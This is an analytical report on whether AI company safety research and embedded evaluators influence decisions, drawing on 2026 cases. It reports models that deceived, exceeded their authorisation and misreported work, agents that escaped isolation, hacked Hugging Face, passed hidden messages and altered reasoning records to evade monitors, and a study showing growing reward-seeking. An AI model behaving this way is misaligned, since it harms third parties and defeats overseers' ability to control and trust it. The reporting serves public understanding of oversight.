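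Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used its access to study how much faster Anthropic was developing AI. Over eleven weeks at the company, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, benchmarks and staff numbers. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the work.

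METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied heavily on a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

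A university probably could not have produced this estimate from outside. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers largely have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic said it had removed material that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also used its access to question one of Anthropic's assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is better evidence of METR's independence than contract terms would be.

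In September, before either company announced these arrangements, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing evaluators' conclusions isn't enough. She thinks an auditor's approval doesn't mean much yet, because nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Financial auditors can keep a client's accounts private because they have long-established rules for judging them, but AI evaluators don't have such rules yet.

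Politicians have run into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and Anthropic declined on 4 December. He replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that some of the material shouldn't be public but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee doing its job. That seems right, since letting a committee read the report in private wouldn't help Anthropic's competitors.

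#### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a narrower task. A team of six from Apollo is spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is checking OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, is examining what models compute internally during training.

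Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that could later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

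The terms for talking to staff are unusually strict. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they reveal assessors' blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

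Transluce has been especially open about the conditions of its access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so if the worst problem is in the internal model, Transluce can report it to the committee but not to the public.

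#### Where universities fit in

None of the evaluators the two companies have named for these programmes is a university group. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Academic partnerships do exist, but Strauss and colleagues say these typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval to publish.

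The embedded programmes would suit universities badly in some ways. A doctoral student needs results she can put in a thesis, and a redaction could remove the most important one. She may also want to work for a different AI company afterwards, which would worry a company protecting its secrets. A senior academic on leave might manage more easily. Universities can also contribute from outside by developing tests for embedded evaluators to run. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

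### Following a model through training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, best demonstrates what inside access adds. The study tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to satisfy whoever is scoring it. OpenAI had saved versions of its o3 model at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

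Nobody could have learned this from the released model alone. If an outsider tests a released model and finds that it follows the grader's wishes 60% of the time, she can't tell whether training raised that figure from 20% or left it unchanged. Comparing the model with another company's won't help much, because the two will differ in many ways, while two versions from the same training run differ only in how much training they have had. Safety training may also hide the tendency in a released model, which is why a training run without it was so useful.

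The study is limited because it followed one run of one model and the researchers planted the beliefs themselves. A model that works out what its grader wants might behave differently from one that has been told. But according to Apollo Research's summary, the model also came to favour the grader over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A company would want to know that about a system before using it internally.

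Outside researchers can do similar experiments on smaller models. The nonprofit EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved versions of each. Those models only learned to predict text, so a university group interested in reward-seeking would have to do the reinforcement learning itself and save versions during training. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, the training calculations would take about four hours on the eight-chip machine, and generating the model's answers would take longer. The group could find out how reward-seeking develops in a small model and publish everything, but it couldn't find out whether reward-seeking develops the same way in a frontier model.

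### Academic work that nobody calls safety research

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that people worried about advanced AI were overlooking academics whose research helps with safety but who don't call it safety research, such as those working on how to verify software or make models reliable on unfamiliar data. Such work is easy to overlook now that some outside assessors are embedded in a few AI companies.

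Some of the work that AI safety relies on would not appear in a count of safety papers. RLHF, for example, depends on a formula for pairwise comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Evaluators embedded in AI companies also need the rule of three as much as anyone does. It is an ordinary statistical method for estimating how high a failure rate could be when tests have found no failures.

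Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large this hidden contribution is, but the figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Adjusted for shared authorship, the six universities published 438 papers on safety and reliability and 3,140 other papers on generative AI. The five companies published 255 and 1,272. If one in ten of the other papers is as useful for safety as a typical safety paper, the universities' total rises to 752 and the companies' to 382, which roughly doubles the universities' lead from 183 papers to 370. If the proportion is one in a hundred, the totals are about 469 and 268, close to the original counts.

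The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a proportion that nobody has measured. The calculation also treats all papers as equal, although companies' papers get far more citations, and it leaves out unpublished work. It may undercount universities' contribution too, because it covers only six of them and only generative AI, which excludes nearly all of the statistics and computer science that safety researchers borrow from.

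General academic research can also get too much credit for improving AI safety. A faster training method might help a safety researcher run more experiments, but it also helps companies build more powerful models sooner. Much of this research would have happened even if nobody cared about AI safety, so its value isn't a reason to stop funding work aimed at safety.

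## Whether safety research inside a company makes its systems safer

Safety researchers at an AI company, unlike most outsiders, have a chance to change decisions before the company trains or releases a model. It is hard to tell from outside how often they succeed. Companies say they take safety seriously whether or not they act on safety findings, and a model that hasn't caused a disaster might have been harmless without the researchers' work.

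"Safer" can also describe the product, the company or the whole industry. A product is safer if it does less harm each time someone uses it. A company is safer if its training runs and its staff's use of unreleased models are less likely to cause an accident. The industry is safer if the total danger from all AI developers falls.

The same research can help with one of these and hurt another. Suppose a new training method cuts a chatbot's dangerous answers from two per million conversations to one, but also makes the chatbot more pleasant to use, and traffic rises from 100 million conversations a day to 300 million. The product is now twice as safe per conversation, but it gives 300 dangerous answers a day instead of 200. If competitors carelessly rush out chatbots to win back their customers, the industry could end up more dangerous still.

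### A test for influence

A safety finding can reasonably be said to have changed a company's decision if the finding came first, the company gave it as a reason, and the decision required the company to give something up. The order matters because a company can look for research to support a decision it has already made. The sacrifice matters because a company would want to fix a fault that annoys its customers anyway, so the fix is little evidence of how much weight it gives to safety. Outside confirmation strengthens the case because all the evidence otherwise comes from the company.

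This test will miss a lot of useful work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would fail it, because the method made OpenAI's models both better behaved and more popular. A researcher's work would also fail if it quietly removed dangerous text from the training data at almost no cost. Passing the test shows only that safety research affected a decision, which could still have been a poor one.

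### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the planned October 2026 launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026, a Reuters report). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, writes that it also tended to go beyond a request without checking back for directions.

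This decision passes the test because the results came before it, Jain gave them as the reason, and it meant delaying a major OpenAI release shortly before the company's developer conference. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

The delay was fairly short, though. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses don't want an agent that is asked to tidy files, deletes a database that wasn't part of the request, and then reports success.

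Outside evidence exists only for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran before that model's release. The evaluators asked the model to complete a hacking exercise and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by tampering with software that other organisations rely on. It attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so nobody was harmed. The evaluators also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

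These tests make it more believable that the next Astra model had trouble staying within its limits. They also raise the question of why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company may have trusted its filters to stop the behaviour, or it may have raised its standards between the two models. Outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes the test results for both models and the scores it required.

### OpenAI's new review rules

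OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets rules for each stage of a model's development and release. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in isolation, then lets staff use it for ordinary work, and finally releases it. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document.

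When the model moves to staff use, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI can no longer depend mainly on isolation. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have behaved.

An accident prompted the rules more than any research finding did. In July, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to be separate had been leaving each other messages on an internal service for software packages. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that this had gone on for months and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The company began its security response on 5 July, a day after the overloaded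 package service became unstable and stopped.

OpenAI did let outsiders examine what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, both published their own investigations. So the reason for the new rules is much better confirmed by outsiders than the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

A decision in August fits the test better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The second reason was a research finding, and it came before the decision. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's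 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. But the break-in had just embarrassed the company very publicly, and it is impossible to say whether the finding alone would have been enough.

Another escape in September gives a rough idea of how much the new controls might help. On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects an internet connection, and its central control system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. If the same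 escape happened again and the monitor was no faster, the agent would be online for about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

That improves the company's safety, provided the monitor detects the problem. It wouldn't have helped much with the noticeboard in July. The review rules are harder to judge, because a rule barely constrains a company until a model fails it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI models are hard to assess so rigorously. For now, company staff will often have to judge a model their employer wants to use on incomplete evidence, although embedded assessors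 can check some of their work.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. The extra time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and protecting its trained parameters from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

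The decision passes only part of the test, because Amodei gave a clear reason for it but didn't name a finding. Somebody at Anthropic must have concluded that the company's alignment and security weren't good enough, but Amodei didn't say what convinced them.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small mainly because research continues while pretraining waits. The January run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in November and December, which makes up for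 much of the delay.

The same forecasting model suggests that another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept doing this through a period of very rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to every new model. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, so comparing them is more useful than relying on any exact number.

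Releasing a product six weeks late can lose Anthropic a lot of customers, even if it delays the company's research by only 2 or 3 days. The delay could also be worthwhile without slowing anything, if Anthropic uses the time to stop a hostile government from stealing the model. But it does very little to give the world more time to prepare for dangerous AI. An outsider could judge the decision much better if METR's staff at Anthropic reported in January on whether the company had met its new standard.

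### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known promise to its safety researchers went badly. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, led it. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

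The promised 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it would amount to just 2% of the total if the company's computing power later grew tenfold. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups to integrate their work better.

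That is the argument for joint teams, and it could be a good reason to reorganise. It explains this case less convincingly, since the team had just lost both its leaders. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, the team also hadn't received the amount of resources OpenAI itself had promised, so OpenAI failed the test of whether a company will give something up for safety.

The episode is more than two years old, and OpenAI may have changed since then. Its pauses in 2026 were expensive, and by then its own agents had broken into another company, which gave it a strong reason to spend more on safety.

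### What employees said in 2026

Many staff at AI companies think safety research still has too little influence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several of his colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition to pace frontier AI development. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reports that researchers who spoke to NPR thought the leading companies were racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind.

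In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

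Anthropic's answer is correct, and it makes the employees' complaint more serious. A model that never reaches a customer can still attack another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but the company also has to limit its own use of it.

It is hard to know how common these views are. A thousand signatures is a lot, but the three companies employ far more people, mostly at Google. Unhappy staff also have more reason to talk to reporters than satisfied staff do. But employees who criticise their company in public risk their careers, which makes their complaints more credible than their employers' reassurances.

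The protests may also be evidence that researchers have influence. Top AI researchers are so scarce that companies can't easily ignore them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best people. Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, the company's president, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

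OpenAI said it ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. If so, its researchers' findings influenced the company more than their protests did. Staff say they had to push the company. Both accounts could be true, because the people pushing were often the ones who had seen the findings. But researchers whose influence depends on being scarce and threatening to leave could lose it if AI takes over their work.

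At the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the firings as a limit on dissent, but OpenAI gave a different reason, and a company has to be able to protect information that could help someone steal a model. Still, other employees, who already face limits on what they can publish, might become more careful about what they say.

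### Safeguards that customers have and the company doesn't

Some safety research improves only the version of a model that customers use. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off. According to Gioino, Chan said this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name any.

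OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. The companies had a sensible reason for this, since a filter that blocks hacking would also stop testers from measuring how well a model can hack. The AI Security Institute switched off the filters on GPT-6 Astra for the same reason, but its evaluators simulated every target, whereas the companies' models reached real ones.

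Safety researchers inside a company could therefore build a filter that works well for every customer and still have no effect on the company's most dangerous experiments. OpenAI says it now monitors all use of its frontier models in research and by staff. Monitoring will also need to improve. Manning said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide what they had done and change the records of their reasoning. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review those records as "super, super unreliable".

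### The dispute over human-feedback research

Some people who worry about advanced AI think safety research has made AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it helped turn a rambling language model into ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, answered this criticism in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that he had never expected the method to be enough, because people will struggle to judge the work of systems that know more than they do, and a deceptive system could behave well until it was too late to correct. He was interested in ways around these problems, such as using AI to help people judge AI. Those methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgments, and most researchers then thought even the simple version was impractical. He worked on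 the simple version to show that it could be done and to get others interested in the harder problems.

Christiano accepted that the method made models more useful, but thought its effect on the pace of AI was small for several reasons. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so companies could have built similar products without human feedback on pairs of answers. Others would also have been more likely to develop the method as it became more valuable. And safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so they probably contributed only a small part of its progress.

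He also argued that holding back a useful method might not improve safety much. People would underestimate what existing models could do, and progress would slow for a while. Then somebody would discover the method and models would suddenly become much more useful, which could be more dangerous than steady improvement that everybody had watched.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had brought a lot of money into AI and intensified the race between companies, and that human-feedback research deserved a large share of the blame. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

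The disagreement therefore depends on how popular ChatGPT would have been if OpenAI had used only the first of InstructGPT's three training steps. If that version would have attracted nearly as many users, human feedback did little to start the race, but if people would have found it irritating and left, Habryka is right. Events since January 2023 support him on how strongly companies reacted. For example, Google merged its two AI laboratories within three months of Christiano's post. But these events don't show how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from the later training steps.

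Christiano's argument about replacement seems stronger for the long run than for the short run. Somebody would almost certainly have applied human feedback to language models eventually, since the basic idea had come from academic groups and several companies had the people to develop it. Doing so a year earlier could still matter a lot if that year would otherwise have been spent preparing for more powerful systems. Christiano also warned against assuming that progress on human feedback is progress on alignment. Researchers choosing a project can ask whether it addresses a problem that companies would otherwise not work on.

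### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Companies can also present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested how easily this could happen by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, which summarises many scores with a few numbers, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about three-quarters of the variation between models, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at the other subjects too. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

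For this they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models, and a difference of *d* between a model's places in the two rankings, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

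Ren and colleagues found that scores on two well-known benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, had a correlation of about 0.8 with models' general capabilities. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with popular myths, and MT-Bench measures how well a chatbot handles a conversation. A company could raise its score on either just by building a more capable model, and then describe the result as a safety achievement.

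Measures of the same safety property can differ greatly in how closely they correlate with capability. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation with capability above 0.9, largely because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.2. A company that reported the Brier score could claim that its model had become much better calibrated when the model had mostly learned more facts.

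Some kinds of safety got worse as models became more capable. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, the correlation between capability and safety was close to −0.9. Sycophancy also tended to increase.

The paper shows that general progress raises many safety scores, not that safety research speeds up AI, which was Habryka's worry. A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general ability can still be useful, because people are better off with a chatbot that doesn't repeat myths, whatever caused the improvement. But if a problem will shrink as models improve, safety researchers can probably do more good by working on something else. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures anything important, since a badly designed test can also produce scores unrelated to ability.

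The correlations come from models available by 2024, and some may have changed. But the Astra models fit the general pattern, since they were more capable than earlier models and still had trouble staying within their limits. That problem is a good candidate for safety research because greater capability didn't solve it.

### How one company's safety work affects the others

Amodei argues that safety work at a leading company can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the methods the leading company publishes, and may copy its practices to attract staff. He says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

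That is a plausible way for good behaviour to spread, especially when skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits most from the story. The case of embedded assessors partly tests the idea, because OpenAI promised to admit them within days of Anthropic. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, or it may have been responding to the Hugging Face incident and pressure from politicians. Its terms were also narrower than Anthropic's, so a practice can weaken as it spreads.

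Competition can also discourage a company from delaying a model for safety reasons, because its rivals may use the time to catch up without improving their own safeguards. For this reason, Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

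Lifland supports the proposal but wants a longer wait. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They agree that the government should be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model. Lifland expects these decisions to be difficult and contested, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would still rather have officials decide than trust each company to weigh the dangers of its own work against the benefits.
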